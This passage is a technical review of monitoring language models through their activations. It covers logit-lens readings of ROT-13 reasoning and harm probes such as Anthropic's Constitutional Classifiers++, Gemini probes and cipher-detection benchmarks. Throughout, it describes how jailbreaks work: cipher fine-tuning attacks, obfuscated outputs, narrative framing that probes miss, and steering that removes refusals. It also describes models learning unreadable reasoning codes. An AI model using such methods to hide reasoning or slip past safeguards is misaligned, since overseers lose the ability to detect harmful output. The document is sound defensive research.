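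The rewriting step is less trustworthy than the lens. One question was about the secretary of state in 2009, and the model reasoned correctly, in ROT-13, about Hillary Clinton and her birthplace in Illinois. The lens produced "Clinton", "Chicago" and "Springfield", but also "Cond" several times, possibly the start of "Condoleezza", since Condoleezza Rice held the office until January 2009. In its rewrite, the small model said that Rice had been secretary of state in 2009 under George W. Bush. The reasoning mentioned neither Rice nor Bush, and the lens transcript included Barack Obama as president.

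In another case, the model reasoned that the astronaut Sally Ride was born in California, so the answer was Sacramento. The rewritten paragraph gave her year of birth, 1951, which is correct but appears in neither the reasoning nor the lens transcript. It also wrongly said she was born in Sacramento. The small model had filled the gaps with its own knowledge and guesses. A reader of these paragraphs would get the topic and the final answer right in both cases, but could easily believe the model had written something it had not.

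The published lens transcripts also seem to continue past the coded reasoning into the final answer, which the model wrote in English. English words there are not evidence that the model represents plaintext while writing ROT-13. The main result does not depend on the final answer, because "Albany", "Springfield" and the rest appear well before it.

### The same concept at layer 20

Fang and Marks ran a separate test that does not rely on the model's output step. It looks for a particular concept, such as Sally Ride, using a vector taken from plain text. They gave the model an empty reasoning section followed by the words "Sally Ride", recorded the activations at the last token, and subtracted the activations for random words. At layer ℓ, the concept vector is

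v_ℓ = h_ℓ("Sally Ride") − average of h_ℓ(random words).

The subtraction removes whatever the activations for short texts have in common. The cosine similarity was then computed between the resulting vector and the activations at each token of the coded reasoning.

The similarity was highest around where the model mentioned Sally Ride in ROT-13, and fell off on either side. Vectors for random concepts showed no comparable peak. The vector was derived only from plaintext, so it carried over to ROT-13 without any training on encoded text. This is arguably the more encouraging of the two results for a safety filter, because a harmfulness probe trained on plaintext would have to carry over in the same way.

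The gap between the right concept and a random one was widest near layer 20 and shrank slowly after that. This is much earlier than layer 58, and also earlier than layer 40, where the lens's output was still mostly unreadable. One possible reason is that the early-to-middle layers hold the concept in a form that the output step cannot turn into a word.

The two methods may also be detecting different things. The lens is meant to detect the word the model is about to write. The concept vector comes from the end of a name the model has just read, and a model also reads its own output as it writes. So the match at layer 20 may show that the model recognizes "Sally Ride" in the coded letters it has already written, while the reading at layer 58 shows the next word before it is encoded. Fang and Marks did not distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

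In either case, the layer where the lens is clearest may not be the best one for a detector. Concept vectors, unlike the lens, can't turn up a name nobody expected, because the researcher must choose what to look for in advance, such as Sally Ride. Fang and Marks also tested concept vectors only on people and states, which are unusually distinct concepts.

### Newer ways to read a layer

Two more recent methods could narrow the gap between the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the vector affects the final vectors at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand ordinary texts. The averages form a matrix J_ℓ, which goes into the formula before the output step:

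softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ were the identity, this would be the ordinary logit lens. Since the averages come from ordinary text, J_ℓ should not learn to convert English into ROT-13, as a tuned lens might. But the readings are noisy in roughly the first third of a model. If the same proportion applied to Fang and Marks's 80-layer model, the readings at layer 20 would be too noisy to use. The basic version can also read only concepts that correspond to a single token.

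The other method describes an activation in sentences instead of single tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to write the description and a second copy to rebuild the activation from it. They judge a description by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

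One of their cases resembles the problem of encoded text. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language, and the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model started writing in it. Like Fang and Marks's rewritten paragraphs, the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these details usually fit the theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighboring tokens. The theme might be enough for a filter that only has to detect whether a coded answer is about poisons.

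### How far the result extends

Fang and Marks tested one model, with one code, on 50 very similar questions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites their experiment as evidence that the lens can reconstruct reasoning in a cipher, but no direct replication seems to have appeared. *All Code, No Thought* measured how well models do math in code, using 28 ciphers and up to 10 models, but nobody has examined activations at a similar scale.

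Fang and Marks's main doubt about their own result is that training a small adapter on converted English may have made it more likely. The closest independent evidence, from Gross and colleagues, eases that doubt somewhat because they prompted their models to write in code without any fine-tuning. Besides the Llama example with "water", they report that Qwen 3 8B retrieved the English word at layer 32, split it at layers 34 and 35, and produced coded characters in layers 35 and 36. In Gemma 2, given look-alike digits, the English word appeared at layer 33 and the coded form at layer 40.

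So English in the middle layers is not just a product of Fang and Marks's adapter. But Gross and colleagues asked for single common words and applied the lens only to prompts that the models answered correctly. Their results don't show whether the English word would still appear when a model writes a long passage or makes mistakes in the cipher.

ROT-13 is also unusually well suited to the lens, because each coded word stands for one English word and the order and grammar stay the same. A code that compressed a whole argument into a few symbols might have no English word for the lens to find at any given token. The BLOOM result shows that the lens can return meaningless symbols even when two versions of a sentence have similar representations.

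Codes that arise during reinforcement learning may be like this. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* cites Ramji and colleagues (2026), whose models learned through reinforcement learning to reason in abstract languages that people could not interpret. Fang and Marks mention a milder sign in GPT-5, whose written reasoning sometimes contained ordinary words like "marinade" for no clear reason. They recommend repeating their experiment with a model that acquired its code through reinforcement learning.

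The lens readings also don't establish that the model uses the English word. Barez and colleagues stress that the method shows correlation, not causation. The multilingual studies went further by changing the middle layers and observing the effect on the output. A similar test for ROT-13 would replace the representation of "Albany" with the one for "Boston" around layer 58 and check whether the model then writes "Obfgba", its coded form. Until someone runs this test, the lens readings support the claim that the plain meaning is present and readable, but only suggest that the coded text depends on it.

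Finally, everything the model wrote was harmless, so the experiment shows that meaning can be recovered but does not test whether harm can be detected. A provider could in principle pass the recovered text to an ordinary safety filter, which would then work even on codes it cannot decode. But the recovered text would contain errors, such as the invented secretary of state, and the filter's false-positive rate on such text is unknown.

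It would also use a lot of computation to produce a yes-or-no answer. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, the lens needs about 262 million multiplications per token at a single layer, before the other two models rewrite and judge the result. A linear probe trained to recognize harmful content needs 8,192 multiplications per token at the same layer.

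## How a probe scores a response as it is written

To stop a harmful answer before the model finishes it, a probe has to score every token as it appears. A long answer yields thousands of scores, which the provider has to turn into a single decision to stop or continue. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented design, an Anthropic probe that checks Claude's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

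### From activations to a probability

At each token t, the model computes one vector per layer. A probe can use the vector from a single layer, or join the vectors from several layers end to end into a longer one, ψ_t. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, joining them all gives 188,416 numbers. The probe's score is the weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant b:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b.

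This score, also called a logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)).

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 becomes 0.95, and a score of −3 becomes 0.05.

Joining the layers avoids having to pick one. In Fang and Marks's ROT-13 model, the logit lens worked best around layer 58 and the concept vectors around layer 20, so a single-layer probe could easily be on the wrong layer. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on all layers with probes on fewer, using about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people hired to break the safeguards, had tried to get weapons information. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Probes on fewer layers did consistently worse.

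Even an all-layer probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In the 46-layer example, the probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

### Averaging out single tokens

The score at a single token is noisy because the activations there reflect the current word as well as the direction of the text. The name of a toxin in a detective story may raise the score, and a harmless "then" in a harmful recipe may lower it. If the system stops an answer at the first high score, one stray high score in a thousand tokens is enough to block a harmless reply.

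The published systems therefore average the scores over a sliding window of the last 16 tokens. To illustrate with a window of four, suppose the probe scores six consecutive tokens as −3, −2, 1, 3, 4 and 4.

| Tokens | Scores in the window | Mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −3, −2, 1, 3 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 to 5 | −2, 1, 3, 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 to 6 | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the raw scores would trigger an alarm at the fourth token and the averaged scores two tokens later, at the sixth. But averaging makes a single high score much less likely to cause a false alarm. A score of 4 alone corresponds to a probability of 0.98, but if the three scores before it are 0, the window's mean is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Cunningham and colleagues tried different window lengths and found that about 16 tokens worked best, while much shorter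 and much longer windows missed more attacks.

A fixed window is probably less useful for encoded text, though this is an inference, not a measured result. Enciphered words take more tokens, so if each word takes three, a 16-token window covers about five words. The loss may be modest, since attention already brings earlier context into each token's activations. The loss would be larger for a model that encodes a draft letter by letter, because the activations at some tokens might contain little beyond the current letter.

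For live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number:

e_t = α z_t + (1 − α) e_{t−1}.

With a small α, the average gives more weight to earlier scores and reacts more slowly to new ones. If it starts at 0, the six scores above raise it to 3.3 when α is 0.5, but only to 0.8 when α is 0.1. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried four values from 0.1 to 0.7 on Llama 3.1 8B, and detection got steadily worse as α rose. On their data, at least, the benefit of giving earlier scores more weight outweighed the slower reaction.

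### Learning from labels on whole exchanges

Each training example is a prompt and an answer, with one label for the whole exchange, harmful or benign. Nobody marks the token at which an answer turns harmful, and a harmful exchange and a benign one may begin with the same sentences. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would do best by giving the shared opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is harmful yet.

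Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the windows that the probe itself finds most suspicious. If z̄_t is the average score of the window ending at token t, its weight is

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄/τ),

where the sum runs over all windows in the exchange. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and they set it to 1. The training loss is the weighted sum of the penalties at each window, which are −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a benign one.

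In the six-token example, the three windows get weights of 3%, 18% and 79%. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.10, because the low-scoring first window has little weight. If it is benign, the loss is 2.7, nearly all of it from the last window. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for giving a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. This suits a system in which one alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. On the red-team exchanges, averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

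### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's previous safeguards used one text classifier for prompts and another for answers. Red-teamers got past them with reconstruction attacks, in which they scattered pieces of a harmful request through innocent-looking material and had the model reassemble it. They also used output obfuscation attacks, in which they had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

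Such tricks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions under normal conditions, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined both methods. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The researchers' first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. It cut the rate of successful attacks by more than half but used 50% more compute than the previous system. To reduce the compute, they put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more, and then replaced the first with a linear probe.

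In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −1, the final score is 1.2, or a probability of 0.77. A strong signal in the activations can outweigh a classifier score that marks the text as harmless, which is what a defender would want for an encoded answer. But the classifier can't make up for a low probe score, because it never runs on an answer that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold.

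| System | Compute cost of the safeguards | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap, then expensive text classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight test questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The compute figures are relative to the compute used by the previous safeguards, not to that of the model itself. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

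The probe clearly saves a lot of compute, since it passed only about 5.5% of a month's production traffic to the text classifier. The improvement in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. A second would have brought the rate to 0.0101 per thousand attempts, slightly worse than the system with two text classifiers. The comparison is also inexact because the test questions, the rewards and the protected model did not stay the same throughout.

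No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak (one attack that works on all eight questions) for the final system. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exists. Participants in the bounty program also found no universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the system with two text classifiers. Experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

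Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% of queries in the first published system to 0.05% in the final one. But in Anthropic's rerun, that first system refused only 0.073% of queries. The exchange classifier and the pair of text classifiers, one using less compute than the other, both refused fewer queries than the final system. The probe's main benefit seems to be reducing the compute that a strong safeguard needs.

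### Probes that read only the prompt

Two related projects scored prompts rather than responses. They are less informative about a model that is writing encoded text, but they show how much a probe's results depend on the way it combines its scores.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained for an older Claude model on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. One probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than the smallest text classifier tested, because one dangerous sentence has little effect on the average of a long prompt. Another probe used an exponential moving average and took its highest value anywhere in the prompt. It performed somewhere between text classifiers that used 2% and 9% of the main model's compute, while using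 roughly 0.1% by the paper's estimate.

Some of the training prompts in that study were in cipher, and some of the test prompts used similar transformations, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report results for these separately. They also warn that nobody had yet attacked these probes directly. Some of the harmful test prompts came from people trying to break other safeguards on other models.

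Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that taking the highest value creates its own problem. At Google DeepMind, they trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on short prompts, then tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly filled with harmless code.

| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
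|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest 10-token window, with learned weights | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Averaging scores over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens leaves a short attack with little effect on the result. Taking the maximum catches the attack, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. The last probe in the table takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, then the maximum across windows. It also has a small nonlinear network before the averaging, so it is not a plain linear probe. Training directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much.

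The effect should be milder for an answer of a few thousand tokens, which is far shorter than these prompts. But a code that triples the number of tokens in a message also triples the number of opportunities for a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in the public version of Gemini, although their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. They did not score the model's outputs or flag an answer partway through, leaving both for future work.

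According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes a probe that screens activations in all traffic for cyber misuse and passes flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists linear probes among the methods for detecting undesired behavior. But *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that the Anthropic and Google studies both deal with misuse by people, and that neither covers a model that learns to evade a probe during reinforcement learning.

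### Requiring several windows to agree

He and colleagues tried to make Anthropic's design less sensitive to isolated words. A probe that gives heavy weight to its highest-scoring window can learn to react to a few technical terms, and biologists use many of the same terms as people seeking weapons.

During training, the probe's scores for the eight highest-scoring windows in each exchange are averaged, and the average is compared with the exchange's label. A harmful exchange therefore gets a high score only if eight windows score high, while even the eight highest-scoring windows in a benign exchange should score low. A second rule penalizes widely varying scores among the highest-scoring windows, but only in benign exchanges. Applying it to harmful exchanges as well hurt detection, probably because harmful content may appear in separate places.

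The first rule is weaker than it sounds because 16-token windows that each start one token later overlap almost completely. A single extreme token raises the scores of up to 16 windows, which can fill all eight places. The rule is also used only in training, and the probe goes back to a moving average in live use.

It nevertheless helped, and the results show why ordinary AUROC can be misleading. On the biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982. He and colleagues also used log-space AUROC, which plots the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 10% to give more weight to performance at low false-positive rates. By that measure, the probe improved from 0.65 to 0.82. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 35.55% more of the harmful exchanges, a figure that appears to be in percentage points. The gains on chemistry were much smaller, from 0.79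 to 0.82 in log-space AUROC for the same model.

Probe performance also depended on which activations the probe read. Most probes read the residual stream. He et al. also trained probes directly on the attention and MLP outputs that each layer adds to it, joined across all layers. In chemistry, MLP outputs worked better than the residual stream on all three models they tested, by 6.6 to 12 points of log-space AUROC. In biology, attention outputs worked best for two models and MLP outputs for the third, with gains of 1.5 to 3.6 points.

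The attention and MLP outputs cannot contain much information that the residual stream lacks. A linear probe that sees the residual stream at every layer can subtract neighboring layers to recover what each one added, although not how much came from attention and how much from the MLP. The separate outputs may be easier to learn from, in which case they hold more usable information for a linear probe.

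When He and colleagues trained the probe on English exchanges alone, its AUROC on other languages was 0.9966, compared with 0.9974 when the training data included those languages. So a probe can recognize harm in text that looks very different from its training examples, at least when the model has learned the language well. This result is relevant to codes that a model treats like a language. He and colleagues also tested the probe on encoded user prompts, but not on encoded answers.

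### Whether probes and text classifiers fail on different cases

Anthropic says its probe catches things the text classifier misses, and vice versa. If this holds for encoded text, it is the best reason to run both.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two text classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of that size. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. The probe and the larger classifier also ranked the red-team exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did.

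This shows that the probe and the text classifiers make partly independent errors, which is a weaker claim than that they detect different things. Two thermometers with independent random errors give a better reading together than either does alone, although both measure the same temperature. The probe also uses a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, from the text classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading activations instead of text. A fairer comparison would include a text classifier built on Sonnet 4. The researchers used one to label the probe's training data but didn't include it in the pairs they compared.

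None of the reported figures covers disguised outputs alone. The 7,000 exchanges pool all kinds of attack, so readers cannot tell whether the probe helps most when the answer is in code, when the prompt is split into pieces, or in neither case.

The Gemini study is more informative because it reports errors separately for each kind of prompt. The table compares its main probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same prompts from their text.

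| Kind of prompt | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks worked into a narrative missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |

The probe and Flash miss the same share of direct attacks, but the probe does better on known jailbreaks and worse on narratives. A different threshold could not produce both differences, so the two fail on different kinds of prompt. Kramár and colleagues also found that a combined system, which uses Flash only when the probe's score is inconclusive, made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

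The narratives are the closest this test comes to disguised messages, and the probe missed twice as many attacks in them as the text reader did. Much of that gap came from how the probe combined its scores. A version that used the highest-scoring individual tokens instead of the best window missed 22.97% of the narratives, close to Flash's rate, but it flagged nearly twice as many harmless security questions. The activations evidently held more information about the disguised attacks than the first version used.

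Probes and text classifiers share some failures. He and colleagues compared their probe with a text classifier fine-tuned from the same open-weight model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two did about equally well on biology, the probe did better on chemistry, and the classifier did better on a broader set of high-stakes conversations. They then wrote 448 harmless prompts that mentioned dangerous agents, for instance in crossword clues and translation requests. Every probe they tested did worse on these than on the ordinary biology tests, and the text classifier's performance fell by a similar amount.

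## Harmfulness probes tested on ciphers

Two groups have measured how well a probe handles a cipher, which the figures for Anthropic's and Google's probes don't show. Youstra and colleagues tested a probe on models that had learned ciphers through fine-tuning, and He and colleagues gave encoded requests to probes that had never seen those ciphers. Both groups report near-perfect scores. But Youstra and colleagues found that a probe needs ciphers in its training data, while He and colleagues found that it does not.

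### One probe for many fine-tuned models

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without giving them the weights. An attacker can use such a service to teach the model a cipher, then ask it harmful questions in that cipher. Screening the training data may not help, because the encoded text looks like gibberish or innocent text. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* therefore proposes monitoring the fine-tuned model's activations.

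To test this, Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark called CIFR. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B. Seven were each trained on one cipher, and the others were trained for ordinary purposes such as general chat and questions about proteins. The researchers then trained a single linear probe on activations from four of the cipher copies and four of the ordinary ones. The probe uses one vector per text, taken at the last token at layer 32 of 80, whereas Anthropic's probe scores every token. Probes on most middle layers did about as well, and only those near the start and end of the network did noticeably worse.

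The other three ciphers appeared only in the test. One was a letter substitution with a new key, one replaced letters with grid coordinates, and one hid messages inside innocent-looking text slightly differently from a scheme in the training data. For comparison, Youstra and colleagues had the fine-tuned model itself, an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, and OpenAI's moderation service (a text filter) judge the input.

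| Cipher type | Probe | Fine-tuned model | Claude Sonnet | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In the probe's training data* | | | | |
| Numeric character code | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Letter substitution, first key | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Letter substitution, second key | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Text hiding | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.458 | 0.000 |
| *New to the probe* | | | | |
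| Letter substitution, third key | 0.968 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Text hiding, variant | 0.993 | 0.885 | 0.807 | 0.002 |
| Grid coordinates | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The abstract claims "over 99% detection accuracy" and adds that the probes generalize to unseen ciphers. Accuracy does average 99.4% over all seven ciphers, but it averages 98.5% over the three new ones. The lowest score, 96.8%, was on the third letter-substitution key. This is odd because the probe had trained on two ciphers that differ from this one only in their key, yet it did better on grid coordinates, which Youstra and colleagues count as a new family. The model may have learned the third key less well. Grid coordinates may also be less new than the label suggests, since they turn letters into numbers, as the numeric code in the training data does.

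The probe did no better than Claude Sonnet on ciphers that visibly scramble the text. It did better on the two text-hiding schemes, where Claude missed more than half the harmful messages in one and about a fifth in the other. The fine-tuned model did better than Claude on these schemes because it had learned them, but it still missed more than a tenth of the harmful messages. Using it to classify messages is also risky, because the attacker chose its training data and could train it to label harmful messages as safe.

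### Detecting harm or detecting ciphers

These accuracies seem to cover only harmful messages. On an even mix of harmful and benign messages, a text filter that flagged nothing would be right about half the time, but OpenAI's filter scored almost zero. Youstra and colleagues say they left benign use of the cipher-trained models "undefined" and tested these models only on encoded harmful prompts. Accuracy on the ciphers is therefore a true-positive rate, and a probe that flagged every encoded message, harmful or benign, would score 1.000 on every row.

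The training data has the same gap. According to the appendix, the harmful examples are prompts given to the cipher copies, and the benign examples are prompts given to the ordinary copies. So, unlike the benign examples, the harmful ones are also encoded and come from models that had learned a cipher. Any of these three differences could be enough to separate the two groups, and nothing in the training data favored harmfulness over the other two.

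The same problem affects the comparison with Claude Sonnet. Sonnet was instructed to look for encoded content and to answer "unsafe" if in any doubt, so its perfect scores on the scrambled ciphers may mean only that it flagged whatever it could not read. This strategy stopped working when the encoded message looked like normal text.

The probe probably does more than detect ciphers. Youstra and colleagues say they tested each ordinary copy on its intended task and on harmful requests in plaintext, and the probe's accuracy on these copies was at least 0.996. If this figure includes the harmful requests, the probe also recognized harm in plaintext. But a linear probe adds up evidence from many features, so it could respond to harm in plaintext and still flag encoded text only because it is encoded.

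*MIRAGE* (2026) suggests that encoding is easy to detect from activations. Its probe for encoding reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 and flagged none of the 1,489 responses from standard safety tests. Some of those tests use harmful prompts, so the probe was not simply reacting to harm. A probe trained on data like Youstra and colleagues' could in principle reach a very high score by detecting encoding alone.

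A probe that flagged every benign encoded message would affect some legitimate users, such as people who encode private text or write puzzles in ROT-13. A provider might still decide to look more closely at customers who teach a model a secret cipher. A cipher detector would be useful for that, but its success wouldn't be evidence that the activations reveal what the message means.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows how much a test can miss when it includes no benign encoded text. The study measured how often models refuse requests, not how well a probe classifies them. Its main test replaced letters with look-alike characters in 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics.

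| Model | Harmful plaintext refused | Harmless plaintext refused | Harmful encoded refused | Harmless encoded refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused every encoded request, including the harmless ones, so it would have looked like the safest of the four models if the researchers had encoded only harmful requests. The other three models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent, but less well than in plaintext. Mistral's drop could be due to chance.

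The encoded prompts came with a template that announced the code and asked the model to work with it. When the researchers put the same template around plaintext, two of the four models lost much of their ability to separate harmful from harmless requests. The template's wording could affect a probe in the same way. The researchers also tried to explain the refusals with a probe on the models' activations, but withdrew that analysis.

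The missing test for the CIFR benchmark is to run the existing probe on benign encoded messages, which would give its false-positive rate on ciphers. This would take little extra work because Youstra and colleagues taught each cipher on harmless text before introducing harmful requests, so they already had such messages and models that could read them.

In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a harmfulness classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They translated 2,800 prompts, half harmful and half benign, into 52 other natural languages and 20 ciphers, and trained the classifier on about half of these languages and ciphers. Because both harmful and benign prompts were encoded, the classifier could not treat encoding as a sign of harm. Its accuracy averaged 73% on ciphers and 86% on natural languages.

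The 73% is not directly comparable with the CIFR scores. Verma and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt and used a small neural network instead of a linear probe. More importantly, they did not teach the model any ciphers. To choose a layer, they measured how much more similar a sentence's activations were to those of its translation than to those of unrelated sentences. For natural languages, this difference peaked at layer 57, close to the layer where the logit lens worked best in Fang and Marks's ROT-13 model. For ciphers, it was much smaller, which suggests that the model often failed to represent the encoded sentences' meaning. The accuracy may therefore be lower because the model could not read many of the ciphers, because the classifier was tested more fairly, or both.

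### A hundred directions

A linear probe reads one direction in the activations, meaning one particular weighting of the numbers in the vector. Youstra and colleagues wanted to know how many separate directions could tell their harmful examples from their benign ones. They trained a probe, removed the part of the activations it had relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. If u is the first probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then the simplest way to remove it from a vector h is

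h′ = h − (u · h)u.

They repeated this for 500 directions. The AUROC stayed nearly perfect for the first 100 and was better than guessing until around the 300th. Each vector in this model has 8,192 numbers, so 100 directions make up only about 1.2% of the space.

Youstra and colleagues conclude that harmfulness takes up many dimensions, and that a single probe may miss harm that appears only in directions it does not measure. This contrasts with the finding they cite from Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request.

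If they are right, an attacker who hides a message from one probe may leave it visible along many other directions, and a provider could train extra probes on those. But more probes mean more false alarms. Suppose each of 100 probes wrongly flags 0.1% of benign messages, and their errors are independent. If one alarm is enough to block a message, the provider would block about 9.5% of benign messages. The provider could average the scores instead, but then harm that shows up in only a few directions might not raise the average enough to trigger an alarm.

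It is also unclear whether all of these directions represent harm. The harmful and benign examples differ in content, format and the training of the models that produced them. A cipher changes which characters appear, how words break into tokens and how predictable the next token is, so many of the 100 directions could distinguish encoded text from plaintext. Repeating the analysis on harmful and benign messages in the same cipher, processed by the same model, would show whether they do.

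Youstra and colleagues offer some evidence that the directions are related to harm. They added individual directions to the model's activations while it answered a question about hacking and a harmless one about cybersecurity. Its answers to the harmless question hardly changed, but it sometimes stopped refusing the hacking question. When they added a moderate amount of the first direction, the model answered with a disclaimer, and when they added more, it dropped the disclaimer.

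However, the published examples make this hard to interpret. Pushing the activations strongly along the first direction made the model comply, but so did pushing them equally strongly the opposite way. If the direction represented harmfulness, opposite pushes should have opposite effects. A strong push in almost any direction might disrupt a refusal, and the examples include no random directions for comparison.

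### Probes that had never seen the ciphers

He and colleagues used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They encoded users' requests in five ciphers and ran the probes on the original model. Then, to teach the model each cipher, they trained a separate adapter on encoded versions of ordinary chatbot conversations. They added the adapter to the model and ran the same probes again without retraining them.

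The four probes tested differ in how they combine scores from different tokens. One is the paper's own design, which requires several windows to agree, and another is Anthropic's sliding-window design. The other two take a weighted average over the whole text, one with weights based on the scores themselves and the other with separately learned weights. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

| Cipher type | All four probes, no adapter | He and colleagues' probe, adapter | Anthropic's design, adapter | Weighted by score, adapter | Learned weights, adapter |
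|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric character code | 0.61–0.63 | 0.9797 | 0.9648 | 0.9803 | 0.9775 |
| Grid coordinates | 0.57–0.62 | 0.9707 | 0.9649 | 0.9658 | 0.9648 |
| Letter substitution | 0.57–0.62 | 0.9872 | 0.9777 | 0.9866 | 0.9881 |
| Letter reordering | 0.59–0.64 | 0.9878 | 0.9821 | 0.9858 | 0.9888 |
| Swapped letter pairs | 0.61–0.67 | 0.9894 | 0.9885 | 0.9883 | 0.9872 |

He and colleagues' headline AUROC of 0.9885 is the score of Anthropic's probe design on swapped letter pairs. The abstract says the probes scored "over" this figure and the introduction says "up to" it. Both are wrong, because two of the 20 scores with an adapter are higher and 17 are lower, down to 0.9648. Averaged over the five ciphers, He and colleagues' own probe scored 0.983 and the other three scored between 0.976 and 0.981, so the way a probe combines its scores made little difference here.

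On plaintext, He and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.999, meaning it ranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and benign texts in the wrong order. On the ciphers, it got about 17 in 1,000 wrong, which is still very good.

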